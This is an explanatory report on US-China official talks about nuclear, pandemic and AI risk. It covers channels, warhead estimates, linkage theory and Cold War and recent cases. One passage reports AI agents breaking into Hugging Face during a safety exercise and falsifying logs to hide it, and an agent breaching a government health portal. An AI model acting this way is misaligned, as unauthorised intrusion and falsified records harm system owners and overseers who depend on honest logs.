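# US-China official talks on nuclear, pandemic and AI risk: who should hold them, and how they get tied to other disputes

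## The official channels and the dangers they deal with

The United States and China hold official talks about nuclear weapons, infectious disease and advanced artificial intelligence, from meetings of the two presidents down to exchanges between laboratory staff. The talks are easily disrupted, since either government may delay them, walk out or offer them as a concession during a dispute over Taiwan, tariffs or computer chips. Few binding agreements support them. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and China has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026).

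### Who talks to whom

Leader-level talks are meetings, calls or agreements between the two presidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held their third substantial meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen on 19 November, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported. Xi heads the Communist Party, the state and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so his decisions bind every Chinese ministry at once. Trump directs only the executive branch. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, and Congress, where the Democrats won both houses in November 2026, writes the laws on sanctions and export controls. Trump may therefore be unable to keep a promise he makes to Xi about chips. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Fakti.bg's *Expert* quoted after the Shenzhen meeting, expected Congress to pass a series of bills restricting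 exports related to chip manufacturing.

Presidents seldom settle details. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

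Envoy-level talks, one step below the presidents, are meetings of ministers or personal representatives who report to them, such as the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi* lists Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among those who sat beside Trump in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and He, Wang Yi and the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, among those beside Xi. Four of those six hold economic posts. Such an envoy can take a message on nuclear or AI risk directly to his president, but he is usually there to bargain over trade.

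Working-level talks are meetings of officials below the rank of minister. On nuclear questions, the State Department's usual representative is its Assistant Secretary for Arms Control and Nonproliferation, currently Christopher Yeaw. His natural counterpart is the director-general for arms control in the Chinese foreign ministry. Neither official is in charge of the weapons under discussion. The United States can fairly easily include Pentagon and Energy Department officials in its delegation, but the Chinese foreign ministry has no authority over the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission.

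The defence ministries are even less well matched. The US Secretary of Defense is directly under the president in the chain of command. China's defence minister has no command over troops through his office. His ministry mostly handles the military's dealings with foreigners, and the commission that Xi chairs holds the power. Below the ministers, defence officials discuss policy, and naval and air officers discuss how to avoid collisions at sea and in the air. Emergency hotlines also link the two countries' leaders and, separately, their defence ministries. A hotline helps only if someone with authority answers, and a Chinese officer will generally want clearance from his superiors before taking a call from the Pentagon.

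Technical agencies also have their own channels. For disease, the main agencies are the two national centres for disease control, which sit under the US Department of Health and Human Services and China's national health authorities. The US Department of Energy runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The arrangements for AI are new. After the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and an official dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (SI Dialogue) and Beijing calls an AI dialogue. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told the US broadcaster VOA that an incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

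The United States and China also meet in the P5 process, alongside Russia, Britain and France, the other three states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The group has discussed nuclear policy informally since 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Undersecretaries or deputy ministers attend some meetings and technical experts attend others, but heads of state have never taken part. France chairs the group, which last met in New York in October 2026. Neither Washington nor Beijing controls the agenda, but either can prevent substantive discussion by sending officials who have nothing to say.

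Chinese officials can hardly depart from approved positions in a formal session. Diplomats and military officers use language their superiors have cleared, take unfamiliar proposals home, and need a decision from the leadership before they make any important concession. American officials also carry cleared guidance, but they can more often present an idea as their own to see how the other side responds. A Chinese official who tries this risks having his government disown the idea. This may have happened in 2026. The Indian newspaper Mint, relaying a CNN report, wrote that the Chinese side had first raised the possibility of visits to each other's nuclear facilities, but senior Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that they had proposed reciprocal visits. Either CNN's sources misdescribed the exchange, or someone explored an idea that Beijing would not publicly acknowledge.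 Outsiders cannot tell which, and American negotiators may find it almost as hard to tell.

### What the talks could produce

Arms control means agreed limits on how many weapons a state may have, what types, where it may put them, or how it may test and use them. These agreements usually include a way to check that the other side complies. Risk reduction covers measures such as hotlines and notifications that make accidents or war less likely without limiting weapons. If China tells the United States about a missile test a day ahead, for example, an American radar crew is less likely to mistake the test for an attack.

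A confidence-building measure is a step that lets each side see or predict what the other is doing, so that it has less reason to assume the worst. The term overlaps with risk reduction, and officials often use the two loosely. The laboratory visits are a fair example. Mint pointed out that a visit would not be a treaty or oblige either country to disclose the full size of its arsenal. The distinction between limits and measures that stop short of them matters in practice because the Shenzhen declaration promised dialogue on nuclear risk but did not mention negotiating reductions.

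A catastrophic risk, as this report uses the term, is the risk of an event that would kill people on an enormous scale or set civilisation back across the world. The narrower term, existential risk, means the risk of human extinction or, on a broader definition that many philosophers use, of a collapse that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A large nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but people disagree about whether it could be existential. They also disagree about engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. Governments do not need to settle that dispute before they talk, because the risk of a catastrophe that humanity would survive is already a sufficient reason to do so.

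### Why both governments

Nuclear war is the clearest case, because only the governments that hold the weapons can decide not to fire them. Each decides partly on what it believes the other is about to do, and the time for correcting a mistaken belief may be shrinking. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) cites US Defense Department assessments that China is moving towards launch on warning, a posture in which a state fires its missiles before the incoming ones land. According to those assessments, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. This posture makes a force harder to destroy on the ground, but it leaves commanders only minutes to discover that an alarm is false. The quickest way to check might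 be to ask Washington, and no third country could answer on its behalf.

The argument for talks on pandemics rests on the need to share information early. The government of the country where an outbreak begins learns of it first and controls the patient samples, the pathogen's genetic sequence and access to the site, so how early other countries can prepare depends on how soon that government shares them. China and the United States are both large, densely connected by air travel, and home to laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens. They also have much of the world's capacity to make vaccines and drugs. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, which makes a direct line between the two countries' health agencies more useful. The case is weaker than the nuclear one in one respect, because an outbreak can start in any country and even perfect cooperation between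 these two would not prevent it.

The argument about advanced AI concerns both competition and incidents that cross borders. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said that the United States has the advantage but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. In that position, a government fears that slowing its own developers for safety would hand the lead to the other, so it would want some assurance that the other would slow down too. The evidence on cross-border incidents is more concrete. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to conceal it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had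 to decide whether the breach was an accident or an American attack. Triolo thinks each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents before the two can agree on how serious an incident must be for them to tell each other.

### The two arsenals

Much of Beijing's position on nuclear talks follows from the size of its arsenal relative to the American one. China does not publish a warhead count. The most detailed independent estimates are these figures from Kristensen and Korda in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

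| Estimated warheads, January 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | about 34 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 586 |
| Military stockpile (deployed and stored) | 3,700 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none or negligible |
| Total | 5,042 | 620 |

The United States has about six times as many warheads as China in its stockpile, which counts only weapons that could be used. News reports often compare some 5,000 American warheads with 600 Chinese ones, a ratio of eight to one, but the American figure includes weapons already out of service. The United States has more than fifty times as many deployed warheads as China, but the Chinese deployed figure is the least certain in the table. It is based partly on US intelligence claims and private remarks by American officials, and SIPRI attaches considerable uncertainty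 to it.

Other counts closely agree on the total. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at approximately 600 warheads in July, with more in production. The same two analysts lead both estimates, so the lower number seems to reflect rounding or method rather than a cut in the arsenal. The Pentagon's December 2025 report put China's total in the low 600s through 2024. The last official US figure, according to El Cronista, is 3,748 stockpiled warheads in September 2023.

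Washington worries more about the growth of China's arsenal than about its size. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, puts the arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019, so it has more than doubled in seven years, and the Pentagon projects more than 1,000 by 2030. To reach 1,000 by then, China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 warheads a year, but SIPRI estimates that it added only about 20 in 2025. Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the current American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). None of these estimates comes close to Trump's October 2025 prediction that China would be "even in 5 years". The American concern does have some basis, because Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

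Beijing concludes from the gap that the United States and Russia should make substantial cuts before anyone asks China to accept limits. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, describes this position as long-standing. On Zhang's reading of Chinese sources, the leadership also wants a force that can survive an American first strike and still get through American missile defences, and it judged the old one too small for that. If he is right, a cut in American warheads would not by itself satisfy Beijing, because the missile defences would remain.

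### The other business between them

The two governments are also bargaining over other disputes, in which a few demands keep recurring. China wants the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory, because it thinks the sales help keep the island separate. US law requires the United States to help Taiwan defend itself, as Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* explains. A $14 billion package was still waiting for Trump's approval in November 2026. He had said in May that it could be a bargaining chip with China, according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*, though limited manufacturing capacity may explain some of the delay in deliveries to Taiwan.

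China also wants the US to loosen export controls on advanced chips. Its companies need the chips to train and run the most capable AI systems, which is also why Washington restricts them. China wants lower tariffs because they shut its exporters out of a very large market, while Trump has used tariffs to press China over fentanyl. Beijing also asks Washington to lift sanctions on individual Chinese officials, because it sees a penalty on a state representative as an affront to the state. Washington's most urgent demand is a steady supply of rare earths, metals that are essential for making electronics and whose supply China dominates. David Meale of the consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted in GZERO Media's *The gaps in the Trump-Xi trade truce* (2025), called China's controls on exporting them a "potent leverage tool".

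The September 2026 summit shows why it is hard to separate the question of which level of talks works better from the question of what ties the talks to other disputes. The SI Dialogue came out of a meeting between the two men with the most authority to create it. The week before the summit, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), Beijing is believed to have warned that it would cancel the meeting if Washington approved the arms package for Taiwan.

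## Linkage, entanglement and insulation

Beijing's reported threat to cancel the September summit over the Taiwan arms package was an attempt at linkage, which means deliberately making progress on one issue depend on concessions or conduct on another. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defines it similarly, as a state's making its course of action on one issue contingent on another state's behaviour in a different issue area. Both definitions assume that the governments could have dealt with the issues separately. A negotiator who will discuss missiles only if the other side buys soybeans is therefore using linkage, but one who wants a single treaty to cover missiles and the submarines that carry them is hardly doing so, because a limit on one is of little use without a limit on the other.

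### The forms linkage takes

In a package deal, governments negotiate several issues together and settle all of them or none, so each side makes its concessions and receives the other's at about the same time. A government that sets a precondition refuses to begin or resume talks until the other side meets a demand. A government that suspends talks halts an existing dialogue to protest or punish conduct on another matter. One form can turn into another. China suspended nuclear talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the suspension became a precondition once Beijing said what Washington had to do before the talks could resume.

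To avoid losing a meeting, a government may also hold back a sanction or an arms sale that it would otherwise approve. This self-restraint is the hardest form of linkage for outsiders to detect, because they see only that nothing happened. It may also be unnecessary, since the other side may never have asked for the delay and might have come to the meeting anyway.

Stein classifies linkages by how a government gets the other to accept them, separating coerced and threat-induced linkage from mutual linkage, in which both governments would do worse acting independently than they could by coordinating. He also notes that a threat's credibility depends partly on whether the threatened action is reversible. A government can halt a dialogue and restart it a year later, which makes a threat to halt it easier to believe but also easier for the other side to wait out.

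Entanglement is the wider condition in which what happens on one issue helps or hurts talks on another. Every working linkage entangles two issues, but issues can also become entangled without anyone linking them. If tariff negotiations take up all of Scott Bessent's and He Lifeng's time for a month, a message about AI incidents that one of them was supposed to carry will wait. After a spying scandal, officials on both sides may put off a harmless technical meeting for fear of looking soft.

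Linkage and entanglement need different remedies. A government can end a linkage by meeting the other side's demand, or by refusing until the other side drops it. Neither will help when the trouble is an overworked envoy or a nervous official. Insulation can help in those cases. It means arranging talks so that disputes elsewhere do not stop them, for instance by giving them their own staff and legal basis. It can be hard to tell linkage from entanglement, partly because governments have reasons to blur the distinction. A government that has decided to punish the other side can blame the "atmosphere" instead of admitting its choice, and an accidental delay can look like a deliberate signal.

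### The theory

Much of the theory dates from a few years around 1980. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) began by observing that most of the well-publicised proposals for linkage seemed to come from countries that dominated one field and wanted to use their power there to get their way in others. They then added a second motive, drawn from the economics of exchange. An agreement may benefit two governments jointly but leave one of them worse off. Cash compensation would solve the problem, but governments seldom pay each other openly for signing agreements. A second agreement that is lopsided in the opposite direction can compensate the losing government instead.

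According to Vaaßen's summary, Tollison and Willett also argued that linkage becomes harder to negotiate when there are many parties, or when each party represents many interests. The United States and China are only two parties, but each represents many domestic interests. A deal that joined AI safety to chip exports and Taiwan would draw in chip makers, the armed forces, Congress and the Chinese security ministries, most of whom have no reason to care about AI incidents.

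Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding an issue may create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every side prefers to no deal. It may also shrink or destroy that zone, or let the stronger side take more. Subtracting an issue can have any of the same effects, so the same theory provides a basis for insulation. If a quarrel over Taiwan has destroyed the zone of agreement on nuclear risk, the negotiators may be able to restore it by removing Taiwan from the agenda. Sebenius cautioned that unforeseen connections between issues, and the amount of information needed to compare them, can make such calculations unreliable.

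*Why Collaborate?* (Haas, 1980) argues that as governments' knowledge and goals change, they redefine issues and link them in new ways. The article draws on a distinction between tactical and substantive linkage. As the terms are usually used, a tactical linkage joins intellectually unrelated issues for bargaining gain, while a substantive linkage rests on a shared understanding of how the issues affect each other. To judge how far a negotiation has moved towards substantive linkage, Haas asks how the parties defined the issues beforehand, whether they are regrouping them under broader headings, and whether all the parties are coming to accept a core idea that connects them.

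By that test, missile defences and long-range missiles belong together, since the number of missiles a country thinks it needs depends on how many the other side can shoot down. Arms sales to Taiwan and reports of AI accidents do not. Chips and AI safety are a harder case. They are causally connected, because AI developers depend on the chips, but American officials tend to see export controls as a security measure, while Chinese officials tend to see them as containment. Both governments would agree that the issues are related but not on how, so a linkage would probably remain tactical.

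All these accounts cover domestic politics only lightly. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) adds a legislature. In its model, a president proposes a policy, and either Congress or a foreign government can veto it. Each policy lies on a scale from 0, the foreign government's ideal, to 1, Congress's ideal, with the president's ideal at ½. If current policy is at ¾ on one issue and ¼ on another, Congress will veto a move to ½ on the first and the foreign government will veto a move to ½ on the second, so the president can change neither policy by itself. If he proposes both moves together, each opponent loses on one issue but gains more on the other. Each opponent's straight-line distance from its ideal pair of policies falls from about 0.79 to about 0.71, so both accept, and the president gets exactly what he wanted. The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Musgrave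 thinks this is plausible among allies, but it is much less so between Washington and Beijing.

The best evidence on whether linkage produces agreements comes from military alliances. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, collected data on failed as well as successful negotiations, which earlier researchers had rarely done, and used matching techniques to compare negotiations with and without an offer of trade cooperation. Such offers substantially raised the chance of an alliance between 1860 and 1945. They had no positive effect in negotiations between 1815 and 1859, though there are few cases from that period. This is some evidence that linkage can work, but it tells us little about rivals who threaten to withhold talks from each other, because governments negotiating an alliance already want to be on the same side and the offers were inducements, not threats.

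### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the mechanism. Suppose an agreement to reduce some catastrophic risk would leave Washington and Beijing each 3 points better off. Beijing also wants Washington to make a concession on a second issue, which would leave Washington 5 points worse off and Beijing 4 points better off. On a third issue, Beijing could do something that would leave Washington 4 points better off and itself 2 points worse off.

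| Outcome (illustrative values) | Washington | Beijing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk agreement alone | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Risk agreement with the concession as a precondition | −2 | 7 | 5 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk agreement, concession and third issue | 2 | 5 | 7 |

If the two governments keep the risk talks separate, they reach the agreement and get 3 each. If Beijing makes the concession a precondition, a deal would give Washington 3 − 5 = −2. Washington would do better to walk away, and both would lose the 3 they could have had. Adding the third issue makes a deal possible again. Washington then gets 3 − 5 + 4 = 2 and Beijing gets 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, for a total of 7, compared with 6 in separate talks.

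Washington gets less from the package than from the risk agreement alone, so this is less of a victory for linkage than it looks. Washington would accept the package only if it believed that Beijing would otherwise refuse the agreement. Beijing would also lose 3 by refusing. If it gets 5 when Washington gives in and nothing when Washington does not, holding out is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of success is above 60 per cent. Washington also loses more from the concession than Beijing gains, so the larger total comes entirely from the third issue.

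Linkage looks much better if the first line of the table changes. Suppose the risk agreement is worth 6 to Washington and −1 to Beijing, perhaps because Beijing thinks that openness about its weapons mostly helps the stronger side. Separate talks will now fail. If the agreement is joined to the same concession, Washington gets 1 and Beijing gets 3, so both should sign. This is the situation Tollison and Willett had in mind. Much of the disagreement about linkage is therefore about whether Beijing wants risk talks for their own sake, which outsiders can only infer from its behaviour.

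So far the example has assumed that an agreement lasts once signed. Suppose instead that a linked channel has a 30 per cent chance of suspension each year, that the years are independent, and that a suspended channel never resumes. The chance that it survives three years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Three separate disputes, each with an 11 per cent chance of stopping the talks in a given year, are enough to produce a 30 per cent yearly risk. Assuming that suspended channels never resume is harsh, since they often do. If half of them resumed each year, the channel would be open about five years in eight over the long run, though it might well be closed when it was needed.

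The channel's fragility also hurts Washington more than Beijing. Suppose both governments settle the concession and the third issue immediately, but the risk agreement delivers its value of 3 only if the channel survives for three years. Washington can then expect 3 × 0.34 − 5 + 4, which is almost zero. Beijing can expect about 3, because it already has its concession. A government that makes a concession in advance to get safety talks needs some way to take it back if the talks stop.

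### Washington and Moscow

When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, the Soviet Union was keen to start talks on limiting strategic weapons. He set out his policy on 4 February in a letter to his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). The Johnson administration, he wrote, had tried to insulate agreements of mutual interest from conflicts elsewhere. He accepted that this might be sound for scientific or cultural exchanges, but thought it dangerous on the crucial issues because Moscow could use arms talks as a "safety valve" while it behaved as it liked in other places. He therefore wanted the timing of the talks to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, and wanted to keep open the option of holding no talks.

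Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, gave reporters the historical argument two days later. He said it was hard to think of an incident in the previous twenty years caused by the general balance of arms, and easy to think of many caused by political relationships. The Cuban missile crisis fits this claim less well than he implied. His argument also applies more to arms limits than to risk reduction. A false alarm can start a war even between governments that have no particular quarrel at the time, so a hotline is worth having whatever happens in the Middle East.

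Nixon was reluctant to call any of this a condition. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* contains talking points for him to use during the Soviet ambassador's visit that month, which disclaimed preconditions but insisted that arms talks bear a proper relationship to the issues that endangered peace. Nixon likewise told congressional leaders on 19 February that he wanted progress on both fronts, but that progress on one was not "a condition" of progress on the other. He held that the issues were already entangled and that he was only recognising this, but his policy was still linkage because he chose to delay the talks on account of that entanglement.

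The arms talks opened in November 1969 and by May 1972 had produced a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on additional offensive missiles. In September 1971, the four powers in Berlin also agreed on access to the city. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger lists these agreements among the products of his private channel with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and adds that they came only after a period of severe tension. The results are consistent with successful linkage, but Moscow had its own reasons to settle Berlin. It badly wanted West Germany to ratify a treaty with the Soviet Union, and West Germany would not do so without a Berlin agreement. Nixon most wanted help on Vietnam, but the Soviet Union kept sending arms to North Vietnam.

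In May 1972, two weeks before his summit with Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow, Nixon ordered the navy to mine Haiphong harbour, North Vietnam's main port, which Soviet ships used. He and his advisers expected that Brezhnev might cancel. If Nixon had held back to protect the summit, people would have concluded that his restraint had saved it. Brezhnev still received him on schedule, and they signed the arms agreements. The Soviet leadership evidently valued the agreements enough to keep them separate from a war in which an ally was under attack.

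Congress then tried a linkage of its own. Nixon had promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs in a 1972 trade agreement. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik sponsored an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 that withheld normal tariffs from communist countries that restricted emigration. Their main concern was Soviet Jews, since Moscow had begun to demand a heavy exit tax from those with a higher education. The amendment had some effect even before it passed, since Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973. After Gerald Ford signed the law in January 1975, Moscow renounced the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

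The amendment alone does not explain the decline. Emigration was already falling in 1974, and Congress had also put a low ceiling on export credits, which gave Moscow another reason to think the trade agreement worthless. Emigration then rose to about 51,000 in 1979 with the amendment still in force, and collapsed in the early 1980s as relations worsened. It seems to have followed the general state of relations more closely than the specific penalty. The penalty also proved very hard to remove. Congress did not lift it for Russia until 2012, more than twenty years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and added new human rights sanctions in the same bill.

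Arms talks continued despite that quarrel, but they did worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev had signed the SALT II treaty, which capped each side's long-range missiles and bombers, that June. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and it never held one. His request is a standard example of linkage, and he meant it partly as a response to the invasion, but he was also short of votes. Many senators had disliked the treaty before the invasion, which made a difficult ratification impossible. To that extent, entanglement blocked the treaty, and no change in Carter's policy would have saved it.

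Delaying ratification of SALT II did not get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, where they stayed until 1989. Preliminary talks on medium-range missiles still opened in Geneva in October 1980, ten months after the invasion. Although the Senate never approved SALT II, both governments said they would not undercut its limits, and they broadly kept to them until Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. When both sides want a limit, they can apparently keep it for some years without a ratified treaty, though with less assurance that it will last.

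New START shows both linkage and entanglement. The treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart, complaining that Western sanctions over Ukraine made it hard for its inspectors to fly to the United States and get visas. Washington rejected this claim. The complaint may equally have been a pretext, but if it was sincere, this was entanglement, because nobody had designed the sanctions to stop inspections.

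Vladimir Putin made the link between New START and the war in Ukraine explicit in February 2023, when he suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack bases for bombers that the treaty covered. Washington responded by withholding its own data and notifications. That June, the Biden administration offered to discuss nuclear arms control without preconditions and apart from other disputes, but Russia refused to separate it from Ukraine. American military aid to Ukraine continued, and by the time the treaty expired, neither side had inspected the other's bases for nearly six years.

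The suspension therefore failed as leverage. But Russia said it would respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired and keep notifying Washington of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Because the notifications had their own legal basis, Moscow could suspend the treaty without ending them. It also had a clear interest in preventing a false alarm. The 1988 agreement did not compel Russia to continue, but stopping would have required a second decision by Putin, at some risk to himself.

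### The fentanyl tariffs

Donald Trump used linkage openly in 2025. He imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods in February and raised it to 20 per cent in March, arguing that Beijing was not doing enough to stop Chinese companies from selling the chemicals that Mexican cartels turn into fentanyl. Beijing retaliated with tariffs on American fuel, machinery and farm goods. It also said that fentanyl was America's own problem and that China had already done a great deal to help.

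The tariffs outlasted several rounds of trade talks. In Busan that October, Trump halved them in return for a Chinese promise to curb exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and in November Beijing began requiring licences to ship 13 of these chemicals to North America. This is about the best recent evidence for coercive linkage between the two countries. But the promise was part of a bargain that also covered rare earths and soybeans, so we can't tell how much the fentanyl tariff contributed to it. Beijing had also acted under far less pressure before. It had cut off counter-narcotics cooperation in August 2022, one of several suspensions that month. In November 2023 Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute and the two sides resumed cooperation, and the following year China put three fentanyl precursors under control.

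In February 2026 the US Supreme Court undid the tariff half of this arrangement for a reason unrelated to Chinese conduct. It held that the emergency powers law on which Trump had relied does not authorise tariffs. The ruling ended the fentanyl tariffs, and the temporary import duty that Trump introduced in their place applied to nearly every country, whatever it did about drugs. Washington could no longer use the fentanyl tariffs to punish Beijing for breaking its promise, or reward compliance by cutting the remaining 10 per cent. A president who links issues using powers that a court or Congress can take away may be unable to deliver what he offered.

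### Whether linkage is worth the risk

Supporters of linkage usually start by arguing that a government gives up leverage when it discusses AI safety with a rival that is threatening its ally, and may even make the threat safer to carry out. Nixon worried about this when he told Charles de Gaulle that an arms agreement without political progress would create "a sort of euphoria of peace". The worry is reasonable where the other side badly wants the talks for prestige or for relief from an expensive arms race, as Moscow did in 1969. It is much weaker where the talks protect both sides equally. Beijing knows, for example, that if the United States withholds a hotline from China, it also goes without one itself.

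The argument that linkage makes agreements more credible has some merit. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) starts from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can gain by cheating today but loses if the other then stops cooperating. If that loss is too small to deter cheating on a weak agreement, the parties can tie it to a valuable one, so that whoever cheats on the first forfeits both. An AI agreement will probably be hard to verify and easy to break, and tying it to access to a large market might deter cheating that the agreement alone could not. But linkage can also spread failures from one issue to another. In Lohmann's analysis, a defection in domestic politics can end cooperation between governments, and the reverse, and under some conditions governments are better off keeping the two separate. Governments that are likely to accuse each other of cheating, rightly or wrongly,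 have good reason to prevent an accusation about one agreement from ending the others.

Linkage can also win support at home, as in Musgrave's model. A senator who doesn't care about nuclear notifications may vote for them if they come with soybean sales, and a Chinese ministry that dislikes openness may accept it in exchange for lower tariffs. This helps an agreement that needs a vote or an appropriation, but a technical channel usually needs neither. For such a channel, a package mostly adds opponents, because everyone who dislikes the soybean deal or the tariff cut now has a reason to attack the notifications too.

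The most serious objection to linkage is that if Washington once makes a concession to get risk talks, Beijing learns that it can gain by withholding them next time, even if it wants the talks itself. Washington would learn the same lesson from a Chinese concession. A defender of linkage can answer that rivals bargain over everything anyway, and that a government that refuses to make concessions may get no talks. That answer holds if Beijing sees the talks as against its interests, as in the version of the example where they are worth −1 to it. If Beijing values them, Washington does better to refuse and wait, though waiting is unattractive when the risk is growing quickly.

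Refusing to link disputes also takes authority. Nixon forced Japan to limit its textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. Exports from Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong threatened the same American industry, and Nixon had similar leverage over them, but he and Kissinger blocked every attempt by officials and outsiders to use it. Musgrave concludes from these cases that a president's independence may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it. An assistant secretary who wants to protect nuclear or AI talks cannot order the Treasury or Congress not to link them to other disputes.

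## The case for starting with leaders and the case for starting with officials

An assistant secretary who cannot stop the Treasury or Congress from attaching other disputes to his talks has good reason to want the president's backing. But the other side values a meeting with the president highly, which makes the meeting easy to bargain over, so some diplomats would rather begin with little-known officials. The two camps often have different jobs in mind, such as opening the talks, producing a text, or keeping the talks going after the publicity ends. A president can quickly open a channel that officials have failed to open for years, but may be no help in deciding what counts as an AI incident.

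### Negotiating with one's own side

Both arguments depend on what happens inside each government. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a negotiator as playing two games at once, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home who must approve the result. He calls that approval ratification, and it includes much more than a Senate vote. An agency that has to carry out an agreement, and could quietly fail to, is also a ratifier. The idea applies outside democracies too. Putnam's examples include the Japanese military, which had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. China's armed forces and security ministries would presumably count as well.

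Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a win-set. Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how many days' notice to give before a missile test. American agencies will accept no fewer than five days and Chinese agencies no more than ten, so any figure from five to ten would work. If the Chinese military then refuses to go above seven, the range shrinks to between five and seven, which suits Beijing if it wanted to give less notice anyway. If the military refuses to go above four, there is no deal. A small win-set therefore helps a negotiator only as long as it still overlaps with the other side's.

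It also makes the other side doubt that he can deliver. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government breaks its word because it gains from cheating, from involuntary defection, where it meant to keep its word but could not win approval for the agreement at home. The two can look the same from abroad, and a government that has cheated has good reason to claim that its defection was involuntary.

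### Why leaders should go first

Chinese officials will not improvise on a sensitive subject, so an American expert will learn little in Beijing until Xi has approved talks on it. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies goes further, saying in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that high-level contact "grinds to a halt" without presidential diplomacy. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, says that in both countries signals from the leaders give "top-cover" for practical work.

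Xi can approve talks without meeting anyone, however. He can instruct his ministries privately, send an envoy or answer a letter. The two governments set up a climate working group in April 2013, during a visit by Secretary of State John Kerry, two months before Barack Obama and Xi first met as presidents. One argument for a summit is that it can produce a published commitment, whereas a private instruction may stay private. An official in one ministry can use a published commitment to show a sceptical colleague in another that the president wants the work done, and an American can point to it if his counterpart says he has no instructions. But two presidents can also publish a commitment without meeting.

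A summit also gives officials a deadline to either settle a question or tell their president that he has nothing to announce. Without one, they can go on studying the question indefinitely. But the deadline puts more pressure on whichever side wants the meeting more. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, another contributor to the National Committee's collection, thought that repeated talk in Washington of several Trump-Xi meetings in 2026 may have weakened American leverage by showing how much Washington wanted them.

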